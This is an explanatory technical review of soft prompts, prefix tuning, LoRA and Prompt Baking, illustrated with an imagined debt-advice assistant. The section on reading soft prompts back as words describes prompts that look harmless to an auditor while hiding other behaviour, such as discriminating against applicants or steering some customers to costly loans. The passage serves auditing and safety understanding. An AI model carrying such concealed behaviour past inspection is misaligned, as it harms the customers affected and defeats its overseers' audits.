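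*Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) puts the same user vector into either a soft prompt or a low-rank update, and trains both in the same way. In the soft-prompt version, all users share a table P of m vectors, and each user has m numbers that turn those vectors up or down:

P_u = diag(z_u)P

With 20 vectors, a user's persona takes up 20 numbers instead of the 81,920 in a separate soft prompt for the Llama model. However, every user's persona has to be a different mix of the same 20 vectors.

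Some methods combine the two kinds of add-on. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) trains a prefix for each user and a low-rank update that all users share, and the shared update adapts the model's internal representations to the prefixes. Similarly, in *FATE-5* the soft prompt selects the personality and the low-rank update makes the conversation natural. Combining the two loses some of the simplicity of a prefix, because deleting a user's vectors no longer restores the original model.

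### What a single reply can show

In the *PersonaChat* experiments, the model reads a conversation that people wrote and supplies the next reply. The conversation never includes the model's own earlier replies, so a persona that would fade over an hour can still score perfectly. In the poll experiment, the model answers separate questions. *FATE-5* comes closest to a real conversation, but its judges gave a single verdict covering all ten turns, so a trait that was obvious at the start and gone by the end could still receive a correct verdict.

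These experiments provide better evidence on whether a persona appears without being asked for. Han and colleagues' prefixes produced some persona-consistent replies with no description in the input, and Huber and colleagues' soft token did so to a small extent. Huang and colleagues' soft prompts don't test this, because the input still included the description.

The measures also capture little about values. Poll answers reveal some values, but only as choices from a list. The debt company would need test conversations in which kindness and candour conflict, and judges who know which reply the company wants.

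### Reading a learned persona back as words

Soft prompts are harder to inspect than system prompts, which anyone can read and object to. Lester and colleagues interpreted soft prompts by looking up the words nearest to their vectors, but *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed that such a reading can be entirely misleading.

They trained soft prompts for five text-classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic, with a version of GPT-2 that has 774 million weights. But they added a second goal to the training, which was to stay close to a text of their choosing:

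L′(P) = L(P) + γ · dist(P, E)

Here L is the ordinary loss on the task and E holds the embeddings of the chosen text. The distance is the squared difference between P and E, divided by the number of vectors, and γ sets its weight. Khashabi and colleagues used 62 texts unrelated to the tasks, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences from the web.

On four of the five tasks, the words nearest to the trained vectors matched the chosen text by at least 94%, and accuracy fell by no more than 2% relative to an unconstrained soft prompt. With one soft prompt that read as a line of computer code, the model graded film reviews about as well as with an ordinary soft prompt. Soft prompts held close to a correct description of the task did no better than those held close to irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by only 0.2% in the largest version of GPT-2, compared with 1.2% in the smallest.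 The method failed mainly when the soft prompt was only four vectors long.

Khashabi and colleagues explain this by noting that a word has only one embedding, but infinitely many other points lie closer to it than to any other word's embedding, and a soft prompt can use any of them. The many layers above the input can then turn a small shift away from the word's embedding into a large change in behaviour.

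These experiments prove that misleading soft prompts exist, but not how often ordinary training produces one. They also involve classification with an old model, not personas. Still, the explanation doesn't depend on the task, and the trend with size gives no reason to expect larger models to be safer. A developer could also be misled by accident. Khashabi and colleagues started each soft prompt at the embeddings of the chosen text. If the debt company starts from its best written instruction, training may change the assistant's behaviour considerably while the nearest words are still "Be gentle, and tell customers the truth". A prefix is even harder to read this way, because its keys and values in the deeper layers aren't in the word embedding space.

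The words nearest to a soft prompt's vectors give an auditor at best a hint of what the prompt does. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a supplier who sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants and shows customers a harmless reading of it, although it makes the model discriminate against a minority. A few trial runs could miss this if they included nobody from that group. A soft prompt that made the debt company's assistant steer only some customers towards expensive loans would be similarly hard to detect. An auditor would have to examine the training conversations and test the assistant with many kinds of customer.

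An auditor can also read a persona back with a questionnaire, which gives scores instead of words. *FATE-5* recovers a profile quite accurately this way, but it also trains the model to give those answers. A dishonest developer could just as easily train an assistant to describe itself as candid, so the auditor would still need to compare the description with the assistant's behavior.

### Moving a persona to another model

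Trained vectors can help with a new persona on the same model. Han and colleagues' shared prefix, trained on other characters, raised word overlap from 9.36 to 16.35 when it served as the starting point. The vectors may not transfer to a different model. A soft prompt made for embeddings of 4,096 numbers won't fit a model with wider ones, and even when the sizes match, the same numbers can have a different effect in the new model's layers. The persona experiments that cover several models don't attempt this transfer. Cho and colleagues trained their method separately on each of three models, and Huang and colleagues also trained separately on each of theirs.

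A persona's specification is easier to reuse with another language model than the learned vectors are. Li and colleagues derived 16 numbers per respondent from poll answers alone, so they could use the same numbers with four language models by training a new prefix network for each. Five trait scores or a Spotify listening profile don't depend on the model either. The debt company should therefore keep its example conversations and its judges' instructions, and expect to retrain the vectors whenever it changes models. It should also repeat its tests after each change, because the same specification can produce a noticeably different assistant. Cho and colleagues' method scored 75.3, 76.3 and 72.7 for trait accuracy on their three models, but its naturalness scores varied more, at 43.0, 39.1 and 45.4.

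## What a prefix can and cannot make a frozen model do

Human raters gave the *PersonaChat* prefixes low marks for consistency. Better training might have raised those marks, or perhaps no prefix could have made the model consistent enough. Mathematical work on prefixes helps distinguish these possibilities, giving exact limits for a single attention head but much less certain ones for a whole model.

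### Inside one attention head

Suppose a customer writes about a loan and apologises for a missed payment. When one attention head updates the last token of the message, it gives 0.75 of its attention to "loan" and 0.25 to "sorry". For simplicity, the other tokens get none. The debt company then loads a prefix with a single trained vector, which takes 0.6 of the attention. That leaves 0.30 for "loan" and 0.10 for "sorry", so "loan" still gets three times as much attention as "sorry".

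Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, prove that this holds for every prefix. Softmax turns the match score zⱼ of token j into the fraction

aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(zᵣ)

A prefix vector with score z₀ adds exp(z₀) to the sum in the denominator and leaves everything else alone. If p is the attention share that the prefix takes, the new fraction for token j is

a′ⱼ = (1 − p) aⱼ

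A prefix takes the same proportion of attention from every token in the text, so it can't change the ratios between them. In Petrov and colleagues' example, if "tomato" attends most to "salad", no prefix can make it attend more to another word in the text than to "salad".

The head then adds up the values in these proportions. If t is its output without the prefix and v₀ is the prefix's value vector, the new output is

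t′ = (1 − p) t + p v₀

Suppose "loan" has the value (4, 0) and "sorry" has the value (0, 4). Without the prefix, the head outputs (3, 1). With a prefix value of (0, 10), it outputs 0.4 × (3, 1) + 0.6 × (0, 10) = (1.2, 6.4). The output changes a lot, even though the head's relative attention weights on the customer's words stay the same. Petrov and colleagues call the added part a bias because v₀ is the same in every conversation. The customer's words do affect p, and therefore how far the output moves towards v₀.

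Retraining the head's matrices can change the match scores, so this rule doesn't apply to it. If retraining raised the score of "sorry" by 2, that word's fraction would go from 0.25 to 0.71. A low-rank update to the same matrices could do this too.

Petrov and colleagues also checked the result on Meta's early LLaMA model. In its first layer, a trained prefix left the relative attention within the text unchanged and shifted the output in a constant direction. The same rule applies to system prompts and soft prompts that come before the text. It may not apply to a soft prompt placed after the customer's message, because the frozen layers would then compute the soft prompt's keys and values in deeper layers partly from that message.

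### Longer prefixes and deeper layers

With m vectors in the prefix, the bias becomes a weighted sum of m values:

t′ = (1 − Σₖ pₖ) t + Σₖ pₖ vₖ

Different messages can now produce different mixtures, so the customer's words can affect the direction of the bias as well as its size. The mixtures still all lie in the space that the m values span. Each head in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outputs 128 numbers, so a 20-position prefix can supply at most 20 of the 128 independent directions.

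The prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined made little use of even this freedom. The attention on each prefix position stayed nearly constant across inputs, so a long prefix acted much like a single vector. Petrov and colleagues suggest that each trained vector has two competing functions, since it must attract attention through the key matrix and set the bias through the value matrix. But attention can't be nearly constant for all prefixes. With Eyuboglu and colleagues' prefixes, a model answered many different questions about a long document, which would be hard if every question drew the same mixture of values from the prefix.

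Extra layers matter more than extra vectors, because the bias from one layer can change the attention in the next. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing between them. Let αᵢ be the prefix's attention share when the first layer updates token i, let μ be the prefix's value in that layer, and let tᵢ be the first layer's output for token i without the prefix. Let H be the frozen matrix from which the second layer computes match scores. Apart from a constant factor, the second layer's score between tokens i and j is then the sum of four terms:

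- αᵢαⱼ μᵀHμ
- αⱼ(1 − αᵢ) tᵢᵀHμ
- αᵢ(1 − αⱼ) μᵀHtⱼ
- (1 − αᵢ)(1 − αⱼ) tᵢᵀHtⱼ

The last term is the original score, scaled down. The term with μᵀHtⱼ lets the prefix raise or lower the attention that token j receives, depending on what token j contains. A prefix could therefore make the second layer attend more to any word that expresses distress. But only the last term compares the contents of two tokens, and it does so through the frozen matrix H. If H doesn't help the model match each payment to the right debt, the prefix can't supply that rule in this layer, though retraining can because it changes H.

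This calculation leaves out the feed-forward network after each attention layer and other parts of a real model. The bias passes through all of them, and its effects become more complicated with every layer. The calculation therefore proves the limit for one head but only suggests it for a model with 32 layers.

### Finding an old skill and learning a new one

Prefixes often perform as well as full retraining, even though a prefix only adds a bias. Petrov and colleagues propose that the bias selects among skills the model already has. They tested this on tiny models they trained from scratch on lists of ten digits, so they knew which skills each model had learned.

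A model with one layer and one attention head could sort digits in ascending order. Full retraining taught it to sort them in descending order, but a one-vector prefix failed completely. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and it still did so with the prefix.

Another model had four heads and had learned four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding 1 to every digit and adding 2. Nothing in its training data indicated which task was wanted, so it performed one of them more or less at random. A prefix for any one task raised accuracy on that task to 90–98%. Without a prefix, the attention layer's output didn't predict which task the model would perform, but with prefixes the outputs formed a separate cluster for each task. Petrov and colleagues take this to mean that the heads prepare all four answers in parallel and the bias shifts the later computation towards one.

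They then tried two tasks that were absent from the training data. The easier one for a prefix was to sort the digits and add 1 to each, which combines two skills the model had already learned. The other was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs in the list. The second task is simple enough for a transformer with two layers and two heads to solve exactly, but it requires the model to find matching digits and count them.

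| Skills the model already had | Task | With a prefix | With changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting up | Sorting down | 0% | 85% (full retraining) |
| Four tasks, 1 layer | One of the four | 90–98% | High, no figure given |
| Four tasks, 40 layers | Sorting up and adding 1 | 93% | Not tested |
| Four tasks, 40 layers | Counting occurrences | 1% | Not tested |
| Four tasks, 4 layers | Counting occurrences | 0% | 92% (low-rank update) |

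The last row is the most useful comparison. The prefix had 12 positions and exactly as many trainable parameters as the low-rank update, so a shortage of parameters can't explain why it failed.

These results don't prove that no prefix could succeed in the deeper models, because training may have failed to find one. Petrov and colleagues also acknowledge that they mostly studied toy problems and that a large language model learns far more varied skills. Gupta and colleagues' prefixes beat full retraining on graduate-level science questions, which would be surprising if the limit were very restrictive. Plausibly, a large model already has most of the skills such questions require.

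### One trained vector and one word

A prefix has structural limits, but it can still make a model produce outputs that words can't. Petrov and colleagues prompted the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with each of its 32,000 tokens alone and got 24,426 different completions, since some tokens led to the same text. When they replaced the token with one trained vector, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences, nearly twice as many, without searching exhaustively.

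In theory the gap can be much larger. A model with a vocabulary of three tokens that reads one token from the user and replies with one could follow any of 3³ = 27 rules for assigning a reply to each input. A one-token system prompt can select at most three of these rules, but Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which a single soft vector can select any of the 27. The vector has one entry for each possible input token, and the frozen model looks up the entry for the token it receives and outputs the reply encoded there.

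*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to Lipschitz functions, a very broad class whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. It shows that for any chosen error, one transformer can approximate every such function to within that error, given the right soft prompt for each. The proof divides the inputs and outputs into a fine grid, which leaves a finite number of functions to distinguish. If the input and output are single numbers, each limited to ten values, there are ten billion possible functions. Ten digits can identify any one of them, with each digit giving the output for one input. The soft prompt encodes these digits, and Wang and colleagues build the transformer to compute whichever function the prompt encodes.

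The same paper proves a limitation that seems to contradict this. For a single transformer layer that meets some mild conditions, Wang and colleagues construct a two-example task that no soft prompt of any length can solve. Both inputs end in the same token, but the task requires the layer to produce a different output at that token for each input.

Because the last token is the same in both inputs, its query in a given attention head is also the same. The prompt therefore contributes the same average value b in both cases, and only its share of the attention can differ. Suppose that without the prompt the head outputs (0, 0) for the first input and (0, 1) for the second, and the task requires (1, 0) and (1, 1). Mixing b with the first output gives (1, 0) only if the second entry of b is 0, but mixing it with the second output gives (1, 1) only if that entry is 1. No vector b satisfies both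 conditions, and a longer prompt still produces only one b.

Wang and colleagues confirmed this with a small model. Beyond a certain length, adding vectors to the soft prompt no longer reduced the error, while a low-rank update of width 2 brought it almost to zero. They also showed that some sets of n examples require at least n prompt vectors, even when the inputs don't share a token.

They could not extend the two-example construction to several layers. They prove a weaker result for deeper models in which every layer changes its input only gently. Such a model always gives different outputs for different inputs, so no prompt of limited size can make two inputs produce exactly the same output. When they trained a soft prompt on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, its vectors kept growing until the loss levelled off. They interpret this growth as a way of getting around the limit.

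### How both results can be true

The universality theorem and the two-example theorem are about different models. In the first, Wang and colleagues design the transformer and can build in a procedure for reading the prompt. In the second, someone else has already fixed the layer, and Wang and colleagues choose a task it can't perform. The debt company is closer to the second case, because it downloaded a model trained to predict text, and nobody designed that model to decode arbitrary functions from its first few vectors.

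Petrov and colleagues soon returned to this question in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024), where they ask whether prompts and prefixes can modify a pretrained model's behaviour arbitrarily. Their answer, as the title indicates, is a conditional yes. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) group this paper with Wang and colleagues' theorem among results about transformers designed for the purpose. The "can" in the title therefore means that suitable frozen weights exist, not that any particular downloaded model has them.

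Petrov and colleagues also softened the wording of the earlier paper. In October 2023, they called soft prompts and prefixes "strictly less expressive" than full retraining and wrote that these methods "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns". In April 2024, they revised this to "potentially less expressive" and "may not be able to learn" such tasks. The abstract published at the ICLR conference that year also has the softer wording.

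The revision is more accurate. The proof holds strictly for the relative attention within one layer, but even the first version left open whether prefixes in a deep model could approximate any function. Readers who know only the 2023 abstract may think the limit is firmer than it is.

### A prompt as evidence about the task

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. A model that learns to predict text from many sources has to work out which kind of source it is reading. An ideal predictor would do this by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. If τ stands for a possible source, or task, its prediction for the next token is

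P(next token | text) = Σ_τ P(next token | τ, text) · P(τ | text)

Each task has its own prediction, weighted by P(τ | text), the probability of the task given the text so far. A prompt adds text at the start, which shifts these weights. If pretraining covered the task the developer wants, a long enough prompt can put nearly all the weight on that task.

Substantially new tasks are hard to reach with a prefix because pretraining gave them no weight, and no evidence can raise a weight of zero. Mixtures of tasks are also hard because evidence tends to concentrate the weight on one task.

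The paper tests this with coin flips, whose ideal predictions are easy to calculate. A small transformer first learned to predict flips of coins whose chance of heads was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The ideal predictor for this data estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). The experimenters then tried to adapt the model to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time.

A text prompt can contain only heads and tails. After a six-flip prompt with one head, the ideal predictor estimates the chance of heads at 2/8 = 25%, and after one with no heads, at 1/8 = 12.5%. Neither is right, and six flips are too few to keep the predictor's estimate from changing as new flips arrive. An exhaustive search of six-flip prompts found none that gave the model ideal performance. A soft prompt of six vectors did, so trained vectors can convey more about the task than the same number of real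 tokens.

The next target was a mixture of two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with an 80% chance. Each sequence was equally likely to come from either coin. An ideal predictor starts by giving the two coins equal odds and quickly settles on one. After a single head, it puts the chance of another at 68%. After ten heads in a row, its estimate is about 80%, because neither coin has a higher chance of heads. The original model's estimates aren't capped at 80%, and its ideal estimate after ten heads is 11/12, or about 92%.

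No text prompt can express this mixture. A prompt with mostly heads favours one coin over the other. A prompt with three heads and three tails suggests a fair coin, which is not in the mixture. After one more head, the ideal predictor for the original training data would estimate the probability of heads on the next flip at only 5/9, or about 56%.

Soft prompts improved the predictions but didn't reach the ideal, even when the experimenters lengthened the prompts from 6 vectors to 25. Full retraining and a low-rank update both reached it, and both continued to perform well on sequences four times as long as those used for tuning. In the transformer, training only the input embeddings or only the output layer also fell short, even though both change the weights.

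The Bayesian argument applies strictly only to text prompts. Trained vectors aren't evidence that could have occurred in the training data, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine how the model should respond to them. In the paper's experiments, soft prompts also brought a transformer with random weights close to ideal predictions for coins of any bias, and fairly close for the two-coin mixture, although performance fell quickly on sequences longer than those used for tuning. That transformer had no pretrained tasks to select from, so selection is not the whole explanation of how soft prompts work. The experiments used coins and one-layer models, and the paper acknowledges that it is hard to say what counts as substantially new for a model trained on much of the internet.

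### Further limits on written prompts

The September 2026 paper by Yu and colleagues covers only prompts made of real tokens, such as system prompts. It shows that prompts of reasonable length can't make a fixed model produce every possible set of answers. This is partly because a vocabulary of T tokens allows only Tⁿ prompts of n tokens, so there are far fewer short prompts than possible long answers. This counting argument doesn't apply to soft prompts, because the entries in their vectors can vary continuously. Yu and colleagues therefore see no conflict between their result and the universality theorems, which rely on soft prompts or specially built transformers.

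A prompt much shorter than the answer loses influence as the answer grows. If the prompt is much longer than the answer, the model tends to give the same answer to every question of the same length that ends in the same token. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping the prompt's length roughly proportional to the answer's. But they prove only that this avoids both problems for some models and tasks, and their theorems don't show at what length a particular commercial model would begin to fail.

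They also prove that finding the best written prompt is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The debt company can improve its system prompt by trial and error, but it can't expect to learn whether a much better one exists. If a trained prefix beats the best system prompt the staff found, it still may not beat the best possible one.

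If the company searches through many prompts and keeps the one that does best on its example conversations, the score will overstate how well that prompt works. For prompts of up to 300 tokens and Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000, Yu and colleagues' formula requires some 2.9 million examples to guarantee, with 95% probability, that the measured success rate is within 10 percentage points of the true one. If the company instead chooses the prompt first and then tests it on new conversations, a standard statistical bound requires fewer than 200 examples for the same guarantee.

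### What this implies for personas

None of these papers studied personas. Their results concern sorted digits and coin flips, so the conclusions about a debt adviser's character are inferences that an experiment could overturn.

A prefix should be able to make a model play a character it already knows. Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and counsellors who are both kind and frank are common in books and on advice pages. The prefix then only has to select one, much as a prefix selected one of four tasks on digits. A prefix can probably blend characters too, since one could combine sorting with adding 1. A company that wants a persona with a nurse's patience and an accountant's bluntness may therefore not need to change any weights.

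A prefix seems able to supply facts that a frozen model never learned. Eyuboglu and colleagues stored whole documents in prefixes, and the model answered questions about them. Petrov and colleagues hypothesise that a prefix can't give a model new knowledge, which is compatible with this result if looking things up in earlier text is itself a pretrained skill. A prefix could then hold the assistant's name, its employer's rules on repayment and a made-up life history for the frozen model to look up.

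A prefix has more trouble giving the model a new way of reading its input. Suppose the company wants the assistant to stay encouraging until a customer's figures stop adding up, and then to become blunt. If the frozen model already detects the inconsistency, the prefix only has to connect it to a blunter tone. If the model doesn't detect it, a prefix may be unable to correct that, for the same reason that it couldn't teach a small model to count matching digits. The assistant would then seem too timid to challenge anyone, when the real problem is comprehension.

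The company might also want one prefix to produce either of two distinct characters, starting neutral and settling on the right one after a customer's first few sentences. The prefix might instead produce a compromise between them, much as a balanced prompt in the coin experiment suggested a fair coin. The analogy is loose, because human writers adapt to their readers all the time, and the model may well have learned "someone who adjusts to the customer" as a single character during pretraining. If the compromise did appear, the company could train two prefixes and have its program choose which to load.

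Petrov and colleagues suggest using prefixes as a diagnostic, since a failed prefix may mean the model lacks a necessary skill. The company could train a prefix and a low-rank update on the same conversations and compare the results. If only the low-rank update works, the persona may need something that the frozen model can't do. But prefixes are sensitive to their starting values, so the company should try several sets of them before drawing that conclusion.

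A prefix can't add new skills, but it leaves the model's existing ones intact, whereas full retraining can destroy them. This limit offers little protection against harmful personas. Petrov and colleagues argue that a prompt can't steer a model towards harmful behaviour that is new to it, but they infer from successful attacks that safety training only masks undesirable skills. Saboteurs who hide bad advice behind a helpful manner are common in fiction, so a prefix for that persona would probably need no new skill either.

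## Adapters, low-rank updates and moving a written prompt into one

A small model learned to count matching digits with a low-rank update after failing to learn the task with a prefix that had the same number of trainable parameters. The update changes the frozen model's calculations, whereas a prefix only gives the model something extra to attend to. The debt company can train an update on example conversations, as it would a prefix, or it can do without the examples and train the update to reproduce the effect of its existing system prompt.

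### What an adapter computes

Bottleneck adapters are small networks that a developer inserts between the existing parts of each layer. If h is the vector of 4,096 numbers that leaves one of those parts, the adapter replaces it with

h′ = h + W_up f(W_down h)

The matrix W_down reduces h to a shorter vector, for example one of 64 numbers. The function f is nonlinear and commonly sets every negative number to zero. W_up then expands the result to 4,096 numbers, and the adapter adds this correction to h. Because of f, part of the correction can apply to some inputs and not others. One of the 64 numbers might be positive only when h indicates a distressed customer, so it would add nothing to the correction for other customers.

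A low-rank update has no such function and works alongside an existing matrix W. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study from an AI company, uses the standard form

W′x = Wx + (α/r)BAx

Here r is the rank and α is a constant that sets the strength of the update. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r is 64, then A is 64 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 64. Training adjusts 2 × 64 × 4,096 = 524,288 numbers, one thirty-second of the 16,777,216 in W.

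Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so at first the model behaves exactly like the original. The two matrices can't both start at zero, because the gradient for each is proportional to the other, so neither would ever change.

A rank-1 update that Thinking Machines applied to all the weight matrices of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had about 3 million trainable numbers. At rank 64 the total is about 175 million, or 350 MB at two bytes per number. That is more than a hundred times the size of a 20-position prefix, but only about 2% of the size of a retrained copy of the model.

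### How an update changes attention

In the earlier example, an attention head gave 0.75 of its attention to "loan" and 0.25 to "sorry", and no prefix could change that ratio. An update of rank 1 to the key matrix can. Write the update as baᵀ, where a and b are single vectors. If y is the vector for a token and q is the query, the match score becomes

qᵀW_K y/√d + (aᵀy)(qᵀb)/√d

The original score remains, but the new term depends on the token's content. Training can set the vector a so that aᵀy is large for words of distress and close to zero for words about money. If the new term is 2 for "sorry" and 0 for "loan", the share of "sorry" rises to 0.71, as it did with retraining.

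Updates to the query and key matrices could also train the head to match each payment to the right debt. A bottleneck adapter after the attention step can't change attention in its own layer, but it changes the vectors that the next layer compares.

In practice, the ability to change attention directly seems less useful than this suggests. Thinking Machines found that updating only the attention matrices worked considerably worse than updating only the feed-forward networks, which process one token at a time, even when the attention update had slightly more parameters. Updating both did no better than updating the feed-forward networks alone, possibly because a change to one layer's feed-forward network also changes what later layers attend to. The experiments used instruction-following and reasoning data, so they don't show which matrices matter most for a persona. Still, a company that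 followed the original advice to update only attention could be making its assistant worse.

### Rewriting a prefix as an adapter

Prefixes and bottleneck adapters look very different, but a prefix can be written in nearly the same form. Let t be a head's output without the prefix, p the prefix's total attention share, and P_K and P_V its keys and values. The formula for the head's output with a prefix can be rearranged as

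t′ = (1 − p)t + p · softmax(qP_Kᵀ/√d)P_V

The keys reduce the query to m scores, one for each prefix position. Softmax is the nonlinear step, and the values expand the result to the width of the head's output. A prefix of 20 positions therefore works like a bottleneck adapter of width 20 in each head.

The remaining difference is p. A bottleneck adapter adds its full correction regardless of the text's length, while a prefix's correction shrinks whenever other tokens take attention away from the prefix, as many do in a long conversation.

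In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) credit He and colleagues with observing that prefixes can be regarded as adapters. They use this to interpret an experiment in which prefixes made GPT-2 label words by part of speech. With the pretrained model, 94.3% of the labels were correct. When they replaced GPT-2's weights with random numbers, accuracy fell to 13.1%, barely better than always guessing the most common label. A small separate network that read the random model's internal vectors still reached 47.9%. These results fit the idea that a prefix mostly draws on what the frozen model has already learned, even though its formula resembles an adapter's.

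### Merging, scaling, switching and combining

Merging a low-rank update means adding (α/r)BA to W and keeping only the sum. This doesn't work for a bottleneck adapter, because no single matrix reproduces the effect of f.

After the merge, the file that the company runs no longer contains the original weights, so the claim that the weights are unchanged is false. An auditor could recover the update by subtracting the published matrices from the merged ones, but would need the original model to do so. Apart from rounding errors, each difference would have a rank of at most 64, out of a possible 4,096, which would strongly suggest a low-rank update.

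Merging also increases the storage needed to keep several personas. Two merged assistants need two 16 GB files, whereas two separate rank-64 updates need one 16 GB file plus a total of 0.7 GB for the updates.

If the company keeps the update separate, it can adjust the strength of the persona by multiplying BA by a further number s. Setting s to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the trained persona. A value of 0.5 should weaken the persona and 1.5 should exaggerate it. The change to the matrices is proportional to s, but the change in the answers may not be, because the model also applies softmax and many nonlinear layers. Half the update may therefore not produce half the gentleness, and a negative s may not produce the opposite character. The company would have to test each setting it intended to use.

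Switching personas means loading a different pair of matrices. Thinking Machines points out that current software can keep many updates in memory and serve them in a single batch. A program that switches mid-conversation should also recompute the KV cache, because the old persona's matrices produced the stored keys and values.

The debt company might also want to turn the persona off for some requests, such as those that only require adding up a customer's payments. A persona trained into the weights affects every answer, so *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) adds a gate that activates it only for certain inputs.

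To combine two personas, the program adds both updates to W:

W + (α/r)(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)

Developers could combine a "gentle" update and a "candid" one this way without further training. But because each was trained without the other, the combined model hasn't learned what to do in conversations where gentleness and candour conflict. Training a single update on such conversations is a more dependable way to balance the two.

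### Low-rank training compared with full retraining

Thinking Machines compared low-rank updates with full retraining on several Llama and Qwen models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and the best learning rate for each. On small and medium-sized datasets, low-rank updates performed as well and learned as much from each example, even though they can only change a matrix in a limited number of directions. They fell behind only when the dataset contained more information than they could store. They needed a learning rate about ten times higher, and in some settings they performed worse than full retraining with large batches, whatever their rank. Training them took slightly more than two thirds as much computation as full retraining.

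Thinking Machines estimates storage needs from two rules of thumb. A network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and a dataset contains at most about 1 bit of information per token. If the debt company has 10,000 conversations with 1,000 tokens of replies in each, the dataset contains up to 10 million bits, which would need 5 million parameters. By this estimate, a rank-2 update is large enough, and a rank-64 update has about 35 times the necessary capacity. The estimate is crude because memorizing replies is different from learning a manner that carries over to new customers.

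Training by reward needs even less capacity, since the score for each reply carries only about one bit of information. In one mathematics experiment, training supplied at most 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 update performed as well as full retraining.

Other work partly supports these results. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, trained low-rank updates to write up clinical notes. With 30,000 examples, updates of rank 8 and above kept pace with full retraining, while ranks 1 and 4 fell behind. But *LoFT* (Tastan et al., 2026) still treats the gap between low-rank updates and full retraining as a problem to solve, and reports that changing how the optimizer handles these updates substantially narrows it.

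Equal scores don't make the resulting models identical either. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, broke the trained matrices down into their main directions and found very different structures after the two kinds of training. Assistants trained by the two methods might therefore do equally well on the debt company's test conversations but behave differently in others. These comparisons are good evidence that a small update is enough to fit the company's examples, but none of them measured a persona.

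### Prompt Baking

Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Baking*, used low-rank updates to replace written prompts. Their method is a form of distillation in which the teacher is the original model with the prompt, and the student is the same model with an update and no prompt. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The program takes a question x from a general question-answering dataset.
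2. The original model reads the prompt u and the question, and writes a reply y.
3. At each token of the reply, the program compares the teacher's probabilities for the next token with the student's.
4. It adjusts the update to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Summed over the reply and averaged over many replies, it gives the loss

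L = E[ Σₜ D_KL( P_θ(· | u, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ P_θᵤ(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ]

where θ stands for the original weights and θᵤ for the weights with the update. For two distributions P and Q over the next token v, the divergence is

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v))

Suppose the prompt makes the model gloomy, so that the teacher gives "sadly" a probability of 0.8 and "happily" 0.2, while the student starts with 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.83, and it falls to 0.03 when the student reaches 0.7 and 0.3. At each token, the student therefore learns the probability the teacher gave every alternative as well as which word it chose. Bhargava and colleagues found that this detail mattered, because the student failed to generalize from a dataset of the same size when they kept only the few most probable tokens at each step.

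Nobody has to write example replies, and the same questions work for any prompt. Training often took as little as five minutes. For the debt company, the method would take at most a night to turn "Be gentle, and tell customers the truth about their position" into a file of matrices. It would also reproduce the prompt's faults, since the student learns to do whatever the prompted model does.

### A sad model and a strength dial

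The simplest demonstration used a prompt that told the model to always be sad. When asked for seven words starting with C, the trained model gave depressing ones without the prompt, as the original model did with it. Bhargava and colleagues also checked whether the two models assigned similar probabilities to whole replies to unseen questions. They measured agreement with r², which is 1 for a perfect match and negative when the prediction is worse than always guessing the average. The paper's text gives −16.24 before training and 0.96 after, while the graph's caption gives 0.69 and 0.98, but both final values indicate a close match.

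Negative sentiment rose smoothly during training from the level of the original model to that of the prompted one, so a developer can stop early and keep a "half-baked" model. Bhargava and colleagues note that such a model was consistently moderately sad, rather than alternating between neutral and miserable replies. This offers finer control than asking for "slightly sad" in a prompt, because prompts controlled the intensity of personality traits poorly in *Fusian*. But this result covers only one emotion with an obvious direction. When the model was only partly trained on facts, it sometimes invented related information, so the company shouldn't use early stopping on its repayment rules.

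Putting the original prompt back in front of the trained model often increases the prompt's effect beyond its original strength. On a set of school mathematics problems, this brought accuracy to 1.4 points above the 79.6% that Meta had published for the same model with the same worked examples. A variant called Prompt Pursuit keeps replacing the teacher with the latest student plus the prompt, so the target keeps moving ahead as the student improves. On instruction-following tasks, it gained 15–40% in accuracy over the original prompted model. Amplifying a persona might be unwelcome, because a very gentle assistant could stop telling customers the truth.

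### How close the trained model comes to the prompted one

On held-out questions for instruction-following prompts, such as an instruction to reply with the user's words reversed, the trained models came within 8% of the prompted ones. When the prompt contained worked examples for mathematics, coding or common-sense questions, the gap was at most 1.4% on each of six benchmarks. Training on one benchmark's examples reduced accuracy on the others by no more than 3.4%.

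Facts were harder to transfer. Bhargava and colleagues trained a model on two news items about the arrest and release of Telegram's founder, one after the other, and asked it 20 questions about them. The model answered 77.5% correctly without a prompt, compared with 80% when both items were in the prompt. With only the news of the arrest, the figures were 55% and 65%. The order of training mattered when two prompts contradicted each other. Adding two separately trained updates gives the same sum in either order, so a developer who wants a later instruction to override an earlier one has to train them in sequence.

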